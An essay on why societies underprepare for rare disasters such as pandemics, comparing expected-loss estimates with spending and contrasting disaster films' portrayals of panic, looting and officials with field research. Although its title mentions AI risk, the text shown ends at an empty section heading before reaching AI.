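# Disaster Films, Ignored Warnings and Institutional Preparedness: Why Societies Underprepare for Catastrophes, and What This Suggests About AI Risk

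## What preparing for a rare disaster means

Disaster preparedness is the work that governments, organisations and households do in advance so that an earthquake, a flood, an epidemic or an industrial accident does less harm. Societies often do too little of it, even against dangers that their own experts have described in detail. Official bodies had predicted a severe pandemic for years before COVID-19, yet most governments were unprepared. In *Why Were We Not Prepared?* (2020), the journalist Dan Gardner points to a 2006 Canadian government report with a scenario much like the events of 2020. The Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership launched in 2014, had led to evaluations of more than 70 countries before the pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, reported that only 14% of those countries were prepared to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.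 Pak, Adegboye and colleagues judged in *Economic Consequences of the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2020) that most governments underestimated how fast the virus would spread and mostly reacted to events.

### Preparedness, prevention, readiness and response

Preparedness is the capacity, built before a disaster, to prevent it or limit its harm. It consists of stocks, staff, plans, practice and the authority to act. The United Nations' *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), which gives the official international definitions, limits "preparedness" to anticipating, responding to and recovering from disasters. It defines prevention separately, as measures that avoid a risk altogether, such as a dam that ends flooding or a ban on building in a dangerous zone. Public-health researchers tend to include prevention in preparedness. *A Public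 Health Preparedness Logic Model* (Stoto, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition that runs from preventing an emergency to recovering from it. The wider sense suits pandemics, since a laboratory that helps to stop an outbreak at its source is also useful for tracking it later.

Readiness has a shorter time horizon than preparedness. The UN experts define it as the ability to respond quickly and appropriately when required. *Defining and identifying the critical elements of operational readiness* (English, Carlson and colleagues, 2024) places it between planning and response, as what an organisation does once a particular threat is imminent. Of the 79 sources reviewed, only nine articles used the word "readiness" explicitly, and many writers treat it as part of preparedness or of response. Response means the actions people take directly before, during and just after a disaster to save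 lives and meet basic needs.

For example, buying hospital masks years before any outbreak is preparedness. Moving them to the wards and retraining staff when a new virus appears abroad is readiness, and handing them out to nurses is response. Prevention is whatever keeps the virus from reaching people. Preparedness has to come before readiness, because a hospital with no masks in stock has none to move to the wards.

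A country that owns masks may still be unable to use them. Stoto and colleagues distinguish capacities (infrastructure, trained people and written procedures) from capabilities, the ability to use those capacities in an emergency. Their example is a country with strong laboratories and skilled microbiologists that cannot mobilise them in time, or cannot get the results to decision-makers. Inspectors can count capacities in an ordinary year, but they can observe capabilities mainly in emergencies. Because serious emergencies are rare, a country can go a long time without finding out how prepared it is.

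### Not seeing and not acting

A society can be unprepared for a catastrophe because nobody in charge saw that it was possible or likely (a foresight failure), or because the people in charge saw the danger or heard about it from others and did not prepare (a failure to act).

Gardner gives a clear example of failing to act. In the mid-1990s, after reports that terrorists planned to hijack aircraft and crash them into buildings, American aviation safety experts recommended reinforced cockpit doors that would stay locked in flight. Airlines objected because the heavier doors would make aircraft burn slightly more fuel, and politicians who took the airlines' campaign donations sided with them. The doors were installed in October 2001, a month after the attacks of 11 September.

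The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disease surveillance, research and more imaginative forecasting help people who do not see a danger. They would have done little about the cockpit doors, because experts had already identified the danger and a modest fix, but nobody had both the power and the motive to overrule the airlines. If most disasters are like that, writing another report to warn of the next one is a poor use of effort.

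Real cases are often mixed, as COVID-19 was. A government with a pandemic scenario on file since 2006 had foresight about pandemics, but misjudging the speed of this virus in early 2020, as Pak and colleagues describe, was a short-range failure of foresight. It is also unclear how specific a warning must be to count as foresight. Gardner concedes that experts saw the threat only vaguely. They could give a small yearly chance of a terrible virus, but not its date, place or form. It seems reasonable to count this as foresight if an official could have acted on it. For pandemics, an official mostly could, since masks and laboratory staff are useful against many viruses.

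The remaining officials see the danger, weigh the costs and benefits of preparing, and decide not to pay for it, which may be the right decision. Not preparing is a failure only if preparing was worth the cost, and for rare disasters that cost is hard to judge by instinct.

### The expected loss from a pandemic

Researchers call rare disasters of this kind high-impact, low-probability events. The usual measure of such an event is its expected loss, which is the chance of it happening in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do. If a disaster has a 1% yearly chance and would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, although the actual loss is zero in nearly every year. A 1% yearly chance adds up to about 4% over a four-year term of office and about 63% over a century.

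Spending on preparedness is worthwhile, on average, when it reduces expected losses by more than it costs. Some organisations prepare well. After the SARS coronavirus killed 774 people in 2003, the club that runs the Wimbledon tennis tournament added pandemic cover to its annual insurance policy, so it was insured when it had to cancel the tournament in 2020.

The same calculation for the United States needs a probability and a cost. The probability comes from *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021). The researchers assembled a record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. Where the death toll was known, they measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year as a share of world population, then fitted a curve to show how quickly epidemics become rarer as intensity rises. They combined this curve with the number of epidemics that broke out between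 2000 and 2019. When they wrote, COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year, or 0.33 per thousand of the world's population. By their estimate, an epidemic at least that intense should occur once in 59 years on average, a yearly chance of about 1.7%.

However, lockdowns, quarantine and contact tracing had already lowered that death rate. Modelling suggested that without these measures, the virus would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. On the same curve, an epidemic that intense would be expected once in 209 years, a yearly chance of about 0.5%.

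For the cost, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), added up four kinds of American loss:

- $7.6 trillion in lost output over a decade
- $4.4 trillion for premature deaths
- $2.6 trillion for long-term illness among survivors
- $1.6 trillion for anxiety and depression

The total is $16.1 trillion, about 90% of annual gross domestic product. The cost of deaths is based on a forecast of 625,000 deaths, valued at $7 million each rather than the $10 million often used in environmental and health policy. The total is a forecast from October 2020 and assumes that the country would largely contain the virus by autumn 2021, an assumption the paper called optimistic.

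Multiplying a disaster's annual probability by the loss it would cause gives the expected loss per year. The last column includes only lost output, for readers who distrust putting prices on lives and moods.

| Rate of occurrence | Yearly chance | Expected US loss per year, all costs | Lost output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 59 years (COVID-19's actual death rate) | 1.7% | $273 billion | $129 billion |
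| Once in 209 years (death rate with the virus unchecked) | 0.5% | $77 billion | $36 billion |

The lower row is probably the better match, because Cutler and Summers estimated the cost of the pandemic as it happened, with countermeasures, and the virus would have killed far more people without them. But the lower row leaves out milder viruses that would still do great economic damage, so on these assumptions the true figure may lie between the two rows.

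Congress funded health security at an estimated $14.24 billion in the 2018 fiscal year, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018). The expected loss from a COVID-scale pandemic was about 19 times yearly spending at the faster rate and about 5 times at the slower one. Even the smallest figure in the table is two and a half times the spending. The $14.24 billion also overstates spending on pandemic preparedness, because it covers nearly 200 programmes in 12 federal departments, including defences against chemical and nuclear attack.

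More recent figures cover a narrower field, so they do not show whether spending has risen or fallen since 2018. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from the US health department's emergency agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), puts federal health spending on vaccines, drugs, tests and related work against all such threats at $6.7 billion in fiscal 2025. It estimates a need of $66.9 billion over five years and a gap of $33.5 billion if funding stays flat. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that the whole gap falls in fiscal 2027 to 2029, when the agencies want $53.5 billion and flat funding would supply $20 billion. The agencies estimated their own needs, without weighing other claims on the budget. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* would instead cut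 the agency's funding to $3.3 billion, $355 million less than Congress enacted for 2026, and end $240 million in yearly hospital preparedness grants.

### What the sum leaves out

A large expected loss does not by itself show that a government spends too little on preparedness, because if nothing could reduce the damage, the right amount to spend would be zero. The share of the harm that preparedness would avert is therefore the most important number, and the one researchers know least about.

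Cutler offered an outside estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *COVID-19 will cost U.S. $16 trillion, almost a full year's GDP* (2020). The United States had 4% of the world's people and 25% of its COVID-19 deaths, so matching the rest of the world would have avoided about 80% of the deaths and, he reasoned, 80% of the costs, or $13 trillion. This inference is shaky because countries did not count deaths in the same way, and costs don't necessarily fall in proportion to deaths. A country that shuts its economy early to save lives still loses output. It also doesn't follow that spending money beforehand would have closed the gap. According to work that English and colleagues reviewed, some countries with lower scores on official preparedness measures contained the virus better in its early stages than countries with higher scores. Cutler and Summers also calculated that testing and contact tracing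 would return about 30 times their cost, but that was for a virus already in circulation, whereas a stockpile or a standing team may go unused for decades.

It is easier to calculate how much harm the spending would have to avert to pay for itself. Closing the gap federal agencies describe would cost about $11 billion a year for three years. On average, that spending would break even if it removed about 4% of the expected loss at the faster rate, or about 14% at the slower one. Neither reduction seems hard to achieve, though 14% is less certain given how badly the preparedness scores performed. The money would also buy protection against anthrax, nerve agents and radiation, which this calculation leaves out.

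The probability is also uncertain, more so than the published error bars suggest. Marani and colleagues give a range of 55 to 64 years around their estimate of 59, but that range assumes their method is right, and the choice between actual and unchecked death rates changes the estimate by a factor of three and a half. The underlying rate also changes over time. By their method, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event when it struck and is a once-in-400-years event now, because the number of outbreaks per year has changed. They think environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would roughly triple the expected loss. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* simply counted the three influenza pandemics of the previous century, most of them much milder than COVID-19, and assumed one every 33 years.

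Very large epidemics make any average unstable. On the fitted curve, an epidemic twice as intense is about 61% as likely, so damage grows faster than probability falls, and the worst events account for most of the expected loss. With a tail this heavy, the average is finite only because the size of the human population caps the losses. The calculation above treats every epidemic as if it were COVID-19, so it leaves out the worst ones. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* objects to a different, much-cited estimate of average pandemic deaths because the 1918 influenza alone raises it almost tenfold, and that pandemic came before antibiotics.

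Difficulties like these have led some researchers to rely less on probabilities. *High impact low probability events*, a review of 109 papers, recommends scenario planning and stress tests, which examine whether a system would survive a given shock and don't require an estimate of how likely the shock is. That is sensible advice for a hospital, but a finance ministry still needs at least a rough estimate of the odds to decide how much to spend.

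### Four explanations

On these figures, the case for more preparation was strong but not conclusive before 2020, and governments did not act on it. One explanation is that people misjudge rare risks and treat a 1% chance as no chance. Another is that politicians gain little from preparing, since they must spend the money now and voters seldom notice a disaster that did not happen. A third is that organisations do prepare, often at length, but for the wrong disaster. The last is that there may be less to explain than it seems, because the failures look clearer now than they did at the time, when the warning that came true was one among many.

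## What disaster films show and what really happens

The four explanations all rest on assumptions about how the public and institutions behave under threat. Few people have seen this behavior firsthand, and many get their idea of it from films. In a typical disaster film, a scientist discovers the danger, officials hesitate, the crowd panics, and somebody competent takes charge. Field research suggests that this portrayal of the crowd is mostly wrong. The portrayal of officials is harder to judge, because films often show them failing, but usually in ways that one change of mind could fix.

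### What researchers found in the films

The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, which sends field teams to disasters, and was an early scholar of disaster films. *The Study Of Disaster Movies* (Quarantelli, 1980) reports a pilot study that, by his own account, achieved less than he intended. It offers observations and impressions of the films, and in it he called for more systematic research on how studios make them and how audiences respond to them. In 1985 he argued that the films spread harmful disaster myths, researchers' term for widespread false beliefs about how people behave in disasters.

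A later team updated that work by checking eleven Hollywood films for five such myths from a published list. They found the films' message mixed and often inconsistent, a weaker result than the usual complaint that Hollywood teaches people to expect chaos. The sample was also small. *The landscape of disaster film, 2000-20* (2022) covers 173 films. Most depict natural hazards or global catastrophes, but the most popular are about monsters and smaller disasters, so a list of titles is a poor guide to what people have watched.

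Han and Curtis (2020), in *Social Responses to Epidemics Depicted by Cinema*, built a database of epidemic films from scholarly catalogues, Wikipedia and the Internet Movie Database. They excluded zombie films and other fantasies, then picked by hand the films that explicitly addressed how society responds. They found two patterns. In one, fear breaks society down into violence and scapegoating. In the other, people resist the authorities to keep their customs and freedoms, as the villagers do in *The Painted Veil* (2006) when a foreign doctor interferes with their burials during a cholera outbreak. No complete index of such films exists, so Han and Curtis could not draw a systematic sample, and their work does not show how common each pattern is.

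Another team, in 2022, compared 30 pandemic films with COVID-19. They took notes on each film under nine headings, including the disease, the political institutions and the public's reactions, and grouped their observations into broader categories. From these they built a model in which an outbreak emerges, spreads and ends while doctors, politicians and the public each respond. The researchers thought COVID-19 resembled this model, but the resemblance deserves little weight, since almost any outbreak has a beginning, a middle and an end. The study is more useful on the scale of the fictional outbreaks. Twenty of the 30 stay within a town, a few cities or some islands, six take place in an enclosed setting such as a ship or a train, and only three are global.

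### Panic

In *Panic*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) gives *Independence Day* and *Armageddon* as typical of how Hollywood shows crowds, with people climbing over friends and strangers to save themselves. He contrasts these films with about fifty years of field research. Quarantelli told him that in nearly 700 field studies he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic.

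How common panic is in disasters depends a lot on how it is defined. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* (Auf der Heide, 2004) defines it as irrational flight with complete disregard for others. By that standard, someone who runs from a collapsing tower isn't panicking, because running is sensible. A sceptic could reply that researchers have made panic rare by defining it narrowly, and survivors do use the word. A construction worker who escaped from the World Trade Center in 2001 described "a mass panic" in the stairwell.

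The films show people trampling each other, but studies of real emergencies have found more orderly behaviour. When a flood threatened Denver in 1965, 92% of the families who fled left together. A survey of more than 2,000 people caught in 952 building fires found that about 5% had done something that increased their risk, and found no sign of irrational, antisocial behaviour.

The 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky is close to a test case, since 165 people died trying to leave a crowded building and British newspapers blamed panic. According to Clarke, customers at first lined up calmly at the two side exits. When smoke and flames reached the room, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack or drag aside the people in front of them. In a survey of survivors, 76% of patrons said staff had helped them. Auf der Heide points instead to overcrowding,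 with three times as many people in the room as its exits could handle, and to the comedians on stage, who kept performing after the fire was announced. Clarke thinks more people would have lived if they had felt the urgency sooner.

People often respond to danger with too little alarm. *Images of Disaster Behavior* (Quarantelli and Dynes, 1971) describes the response to Hurricane Carla in 1961. Newspapers wrote of near panic as more than half a million people left the coasts of Texas and Louisiana, but about 35% of residents stayed at home and another 22% stayed in their own communities, mostly with friends or relatives. Before the 1976 flood that killed 146 people in Colorado's Big Thompson Canyon, people disbelieved the warnings because it wasn't raining where they were.

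Panic does happen, but researchers think it requires people to believe that they are in a confined space with the exits closing, that flight is the only way to survive, and that nobody will help them. Clarke mentions uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm in the Second World War and some football stampedes. Even then, the crowd may not be the main cause of the deaths. In Ghana in 2001, 130 people died at a football match after police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 and the exits were locked.

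Invisible dangers are another partial exception. After chemical or radiological accidents, people sometimes take a vague warning to mean the worst is likely and leave without being told to. A virus is invisible too, but the influenza of 1918 killed more than half a million Americans without causing a mass flight from the cities. Officials who banned gatherings or required masks met resistance, and volunteers carried food to the sick in tenements.

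Epidemics do lead people to blame others, though. Han and Curtis describe the massacres of Jews during the Black Death, the accusations against Muslims during the 1994 plague outbreak in Surat, India, and the hostility to Chinatowns after SARS. Crowds also rioted against doctors and governments during cholera outbreaks in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The historical record therefore supports films about scapegoating better than films about stampedes.

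### Helplessness and looting

In real disasters, most of the early rescuers are other survivors, whereas survivors in films often wait for a hero or a uniformed rescuer. After a tornado struck Wichita Falls, Texas, in 1979, only 13% of the people rescued said their rescuer was recognisably from an emergency organisation. Among uninjured victims, 59% helped somebody else within minutes. After the 1992 gas explosions in Guadalajara, Mexico, researchers interviewed 43 people who had been buried alive. Relatives, neighbours and others nearby had dug out all of them within two hours. Most of the people the professional teams found later were dead, which explains why quick help from neighbours matters so much. The interviews overrepresent quick rescues, however, because people who died could not be interviewed.

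Looting also appears to be rarer than disaster films show, though the evidence is weaker. In New Orleans, major crime in the month of Hurricane Betsy in 1965 was 26% lower than in the same month a year earlier, and burglaries fell from 617 to 425. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, staff fled nearby banks and left money on the counters, and nobody took it. Police figures can mislead after a disaster, because residents have left, officers are busy and some victims never file a report. Still, a lot of crimes would have to be missing from the New Orleans figures for there to have been a crime wave.

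Looting is more common in riots and civil disorder than after natural disasters. When it follows a natural disaster, the looters usually come from outside the community, and after the 1989 San Francisco Bay Area earthquake most of the few dozen cases were in places that already had high crime. Auf der Heide warns that most of this research comes from the United States. Quarantelli and Dynes were more confident that the findings apply elsewhere. Teams from their centre had also worked in countries including Japan, Chile and Iran, and the similarities struck them more than the differences.

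### *Contagion* and 2020

Reviewers praised the science in Steven Soderbergh's *Contagion* (2011), so it is a fair test of what a careful film can get right. It follows scientists at the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) as they fight a fictional virus, MEV-1.

**Detection.** In *Contagion*, an American traveller dies within days of coming home from Hong Kong, and investigators trace her contacts. The virus is easy to notice because it kills 20–30% of those it infects and causes symptoms within a couple of days. COVID-19 killed around 2% of confirmed cases, could take 14 days to cause symptoms, and caused none in many carriers. By depicting a deadlier, faster-acting virus, the film was too pessimistic about deaths (2.5 million in the United States at one point, against a real toll of more than one million) and too optimistic about detection.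 Its last scene shows how the virus passed from a bat to a pig to a chef, whereas nobody has identified the first human case of COVID-19.

Mass testing plays little part in the plot of a pandemic film because the sick are easy to spot. In 2020, testing was crucial because only a test could identify people who carried COVID-19 without symptoms, but the CDC's first test kits were faulty.

The film's health officials are mostly candid with the public, which they brief on television. Their worst lapse comes when the head of the CDC privately tells his fiancée to leave Chicago before the army closes it off. In early 2020, by contrast, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadly while playing it down in public, and governments gave conflicting advice on masks.

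In *Contagion*, CDC scientists have a vaccine within weeks, and one of them tests it by injecting herself. Real COVID-19 vaccine developers had a design almost as quickly, but they then had to run trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. Western regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, whereas a vaccine usually takes years.

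In *Contagion*, officials allocate vaccine doses by a lottery of birth dates, and federal troops guard the vaccination centres. Real governments mostly allocated Covid-19 vaccines by age, occupation and medical risk. The film's drama comes from people who cannot get a dose. Rich countries were short of doses for some months in 2021, and then had to deal with many people who refused them.

The film seems most accurate about **public trust**. A blogger, Alan Krumwiede, spreads conspiracy theories and promotes a useless herbal remedy, forsythia. Both had equivalents in 2020, but the president himself promoted an unproven drug, hydroxychloroquine, so official information was harder to tell from rumour than in the film. Han and Curtis attribute much of the unrest in the film to the authorities' poor response and a lack of reliable information. In *Suspicious minds* (2020), they argue that distrust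 is a crucial factor when people reject quarantines.

Soderbergh also shows fifty states acting in fifty different ways and shoppers stripping a supermarket, and both happened in 2020. Panic buying is a poor example of panic, since a shopper who expects empty shelves tomorrow has a good reason to go today. The film was too dark about public order. It shows riots in major cities and soldiers enforcing curfews, whereas people in 2020 typically stayed at home for weeks under a lockdown that most accepted at first.

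### What drama leaves out

In *Interpreting the Pandemic for Decision Making and Action* (2020), the disaster scholar David Alexander describes the usual film hero as a misunderstood visionary who alone can see the truth. Alexander had taught pandemic scenarios at least once a year for more than a decade, using material anyone could obtain, and did not consider this visionary. By March 2020, he wrote, governments had to improvise hospital beds, protective equipment, ventilators and substitute wages all at once.

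*Microbial pathogens in the movies* describes a shift in films from the lone scientist hero of the 1930s to groups of technical specialists, and *Contagion* clearly fits the newer pattern. But a film about a team of virologists still leaves out the people who have to decide how many masks to order, find the money in a year without an outbreak, and replace the stock when it expires. In Script Magazine's *Beyond Spectacle*, the disaster researcher Samantha Montano complains that most characters are firefighters, police officers, mayors or "a random divorced dad saving his kid". She would like less spectacle and more about the people who coordinate a response.

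Screenwriters tend to turn divided authority into a quarrel between two people. In the television film *Pandemic* (2007), the mayor of Los Angeles and the governor of California fight over who gives the orders, and they settle it by the end. When the law splits responsibility between a city, a state and a federal agency, the problem remains even after the officials reconcile.

Long periods of time are harder still to film. On screen, the gap between the warning and the disaster is usually days or months. The Canadian government had its pandemic scenario 14 years before COVID-19, and the important decisions in those years were mostly to do nothing. Much of what turns a hazard into a disaster also builds up slowly. *Sociology of Disasters* (Peek et al., 2021) explains disasters as the product of a natural hazard, the condition of buildings and infrastructure, and the structure of society. A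 film can show an earthquake in a minute, but the decades of weak building inspection before it are much harder to show.

Prevented disasters are perhaps the largest omission from disaster films. In 1947 a traveller brought smallpox to New York. People queued for vaccination, and the city vaccinated millions within weeks. Twelve people caught the disease and two died. *The Killer That Stalked New York* (1950) retells these events, but in the film the serum runs out, officials try to hide the shortage, and the city falls into mass panic.

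### Officials who ignore the warning

Some films do show institutions failing. In *Quiet Killer* (1992), the mayor of New York resists warning citizens about plague because he expects them to panic. In *Death in Venice* (1971), the city conceals cholera from its visitors. The mayor in *Jaws* (1975) keeps the beaches open after a shark attack because the town depends on its summer trade, and more people die. In *Don't Look Up* (2021), two astronomers report that a comet will destroy most life on Earth in about six months. The president first ignores them, then launches a mission to deflect the comet, then calls it back so that a technology company can mine the comet. Because these films are about failures to act rather than failures of foresight, they are closer to the story of the cockpit doors than the average disaster film is.

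Disaster films make the decision to act on a warning much easier than it usually is. In *Don't Look Up*, the comet is virtually certain to hit on a known date, and the audience knows the astronomers are right. A pandemic planner before 2020 could warn only of a small yearly chance of an outbreak from an unknown virus. The mayor in *Jaws* is closer to a real official, since closing the beaches has a definite cost and the shark might have moved on. But he faces one danger at a time and learns within days that he was wrong, whereas a health minister who neglects a stockpile will probably leave office before anyone needs it.

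The remedy in these films is also too simple. Once the mayor in *Jaws* gives in, he signs a contract and three men go out in a boat to kill the shark. In *Don't Look Up*, the first mission launches and fails only because the president calls it back. In both films, the means of dealing with the danger are available as soon as the person in charge wants to use them. A real government that accepts the warning only on the day an outbreak begins may not have the masks, laboratories and trained staff it needs, because these take years to build up.

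## Do films change what viewers and officials do?

A misleading film does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on the belief. Researchers have tested this mostly with films about climate change, and have found small shifts in what viewers worry about and weaker evidence that viewers act differently. Some officials expect crowds to behave as they do in disaster films, but nobody has shown that they got this idea from films.

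### Audiences before and after

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on a sudden ice age. Leiserowitz's article, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, reports three national surveys he ran in the United States a week before the film's release, three weeks after it, and again four months later. Of the people who saw the film, 83% said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who did not. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could cause a new ice age, which *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) rates as very improbable or false. If the film caused these differences, it misled people as well as alarming them.

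The film may not have caused the difference between viewers and non-viewers, because people chose whether to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographics and politics, but this can't remove every difference between people who go to a climate film and people who stay at home. Big Think makes the same objection about *The Passion of the Christ*, whose audience was already strongly religious and left with its beliefs reinforced. The objection is probably weaker for a blockbuster. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) asked filmgoers in Norwich, England, why they had come to *The Day After Tomorrow*. They found that 74% liked the trailer and only 5% mentioned an interest in climate or environmental films.

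Even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised national concern by only about one percentage point, because Leiserowitz estimates that 10% of the US population saw it.

Lowe and colleagues questioned the same 301 filmgoers just before and just after the screening, which avoided the problem of comparing different people. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. About 61% of the audience did not change their answer, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less so. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, which suggests that the film made viewers uneasy about the environment in general more than it taught them about the climate.

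After the film, the same viewers thought they were less likely to experience climate change in their own lifetimes, with the average falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Among 1,118 cinemagoers in six German cities, Reusswig and colleagues likewise found that the perceived probability of climate change dropped while willingness to act grew. Spectacle seems to make a danger both more frightening and less believable. One Norwich viewer complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

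Neither team had a control group that watched something else, so some of the change could have come from viewers answering the same questions twice in one evening. It is also unclear how long the effects lasted. Lowe and colleagues brought eleven viewers back a month later. Some reported recycling more, while others said daily life had soon crowded out the worry. Leiserowitz and a colleague found that traffic to climate websites also rose only temporarily, staying higher from 10 days before the film's release to 19 days after. They also found that two organisations missed the first week of extra interest because they waited until the release date to launch their sites.

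### Satire, zombies and a dog called Gilbert

Adam McKay meant the comet in *Don't Look Up* as an allegory for climate change. Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* uses a survey of 2,045 Americans from April and May 2022, a few months after the film reached Netflix. Among both Republicans and Democrats, viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the story held stronger pro-environmental attitudes. But people who already care about the climate may find a film about it more absorbing, and a single survey cannot show whether the absorption or the attitudes came first. Viewers who were only moderately absorbed felt less motivated to act than people who had not seen the film, which is evidence against the idea that the film persuades everyone who watches it.

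The evidence on pandemic films has the same weakness. In April 2020, Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic practice*, asked 310 Americans about their viewing habits and how they were coping with COVID-19. People who had seen several pandemic films felt better prepared than people who had seen none. Fans of zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films also felt better prepared and reported less distress. The researchers suggest that frightening fiction lets people rehearse for real events, but they acknowledge that their study is correlational. Someone who often thinks about catastrophe might both watch zombie films and stock up on food. The participants also rated their own preparedness, and nobody verified their ratings.

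A randomised experiment avoids these difficulties, because participants are assigned at random to see the story or not. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports one with 5,879 Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change but did not know that Congress had recently passed a large climate law. Some watched a factual video about the law. Others watched the same video followed by a five-minute cartoon in which a young woman's dog dies in a heatwave. She organises a march, thousands of people come, and the government passes a climate bill.

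The factual video barely changed people's belief that government responds to citizens (0.07 standard deviations). The cartoon raised it by a further 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for a five-minute animation that cost about $11,000. The cartoon also increased donations to climate lobbying groups by 19% and made people 54% more likely to look for information about nearby marches, but it had no detectable effect on emails to Congress. The effects were still strong one to four days later, in a follow-up survey that the researchers presented as someone else's.

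This is good evidence that fiction can cause people to act, at least briefly and at little cost. The donations came out of an $80 bonus that only one participant would win, so giving all of it away cost the average participant a cent or two in expectation. The participants were also easy to persuade, since 59% were Democrats and 9% Republicans. And the cartoon differs a lot from a disaster film because it shows ordinary people doing something that works. After *The Day After Tomorrow*, 15% of the Norwich audience said that they would like to help but didn't know enough about how. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera... action?*, argues that people need to believe they can do something about a problem before they will act, which fits the cartoon's success.

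### What police and safety staff believe

Films' effect on officials matters more than their effect on audiences, because a mayor who expects people to panic can delay a warning to a whole city. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) traces this expectation through disaster films back to *Panic in the Streets* (1950), in which the New Orleans authorities keep a deadly threat secret because they fear how the public will react.

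In *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies*, Drury, Novelli and Stott asked 448 people in the United Kingdom whether they believed the myths of panic, disorder and helplessness, and whether officials should restrict information about the danger. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), where 4 is neutral.

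| Group | Crowds panic | Disorder breaks out | Survivors are helpless | Restrict information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 4.07 | 4.17 | 2.92 | 2.76 |
| Civilian safety professionals | 3.86 | 4.36 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Football stewards | 5.77 | 4.79 | 3.38 | 3.75 |
| General public | 5.30 | 4.95 | 3.20 | 3.47 |
| Students | 5.42 | 4.45 | 2.88 | 3.38 |

The police and the safety professionals were neutral on the claim that crowds panic, but they agreed with many of its component ideas, such as that fear spreads by contagion and that emotion overcomes reason. Every group rejected the idea that people in emergencies are helpless and agreed that they cooperate. The police agreed both that crowds exaggerate danger and that people underestimate it. Most people seem to hold two conflicting views of crowds, and a questionnaire can't show which one they would act on in an emergency.

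All five groups opposed restricting information, the police most firmly, so these officials would not recommend the cover-up in *Panic in the Streets*. But individuals who believed more strongly in panic were more willing to withhold information from the public, and this belief accounted for 19% of the variation in their answers. Belief in disorder accounted for 23% of the variation in support for coercion, though this figure is probably too high because one of the questions about coercion included the claim that crowds panic. The researchers also used a convenience sample, recruited partly through sympathetic colleagues and training events. The sample did not include the ministers and mayors who decide when to issue a warning.

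None of this shows that films caused the beliefs. Drury and colleagues did not measure what anyone had watched. Clarke writes that films fuel the idea of panic, but he offers no audience data. Psychologists were writing about contagious fear in crowds by 1920, so screenwriters may have borrowed a common belief. Training looks like a better predictor than viewing habits, because the stewards, who had the least training, held views closer to the public's than to those of the police.

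### Elite panic

Sociologists use the term "elite panic" for the fears and mistakes of people in authority during a disaster. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) propose that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They draw on examples, including the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive". That seems right, because examples can establish that elite panic happens but not how often.

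Fear of public panic can delay or weaken a warning. Clarke writes that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was, because they wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". President Trump gave a similar reason for playing down COVID-19. Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, urged residents in the early weeks of the pandemic to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic.

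These explanations deserve some scepticism. A utility may want to protect its reputation and a mayor may want to keep shops open, and "we did not want to cause panic" sounds better than either reason. Blaming the crowd afterwards also draws attention away from failures such as the overcrowding at the Beverly Hills Supper Club. Clarke makes the same point about the crush that killed eleven people outside a Who concert in Cincinnati in 1979.

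False reassurance also makes later warnings less credible. While the US Army was destroying its chemical weapons, its representatives said that none of the chemicals could escape. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and the Army again said that nobody was in danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. Clarke warns that if a dangerous leak happens, the neighbours may not believe the Army's instructions.

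Hurricane Katrina is the best-known case of officials diverting rescuers to police work. The storm struck New Orleans on 29 August 2005 and the levees failed. Two days later, with thousands of people still stranded, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and go after looters. Governor Kathleen Blanco announced that National Guard troops were arriving with loaded rifles and would be willing to kill. Journalists later found little evidence for the reports of mass murder and rape in the Superdome, where many residents had sheltered.

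Nagin was responding partly to real looting, and broken communications made rumours hard to check. Nobody knows how many people died because the police stopped looking for them. Still, the order moved rescuers from helping people in immediate danger to protecting property. It probably looked more reasonable to officials who thought, from rumours and live television, that the city was collapsing into violence. We can only guess whether old films made the rumours easier to believe.

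### Presidents, ministers and fiction

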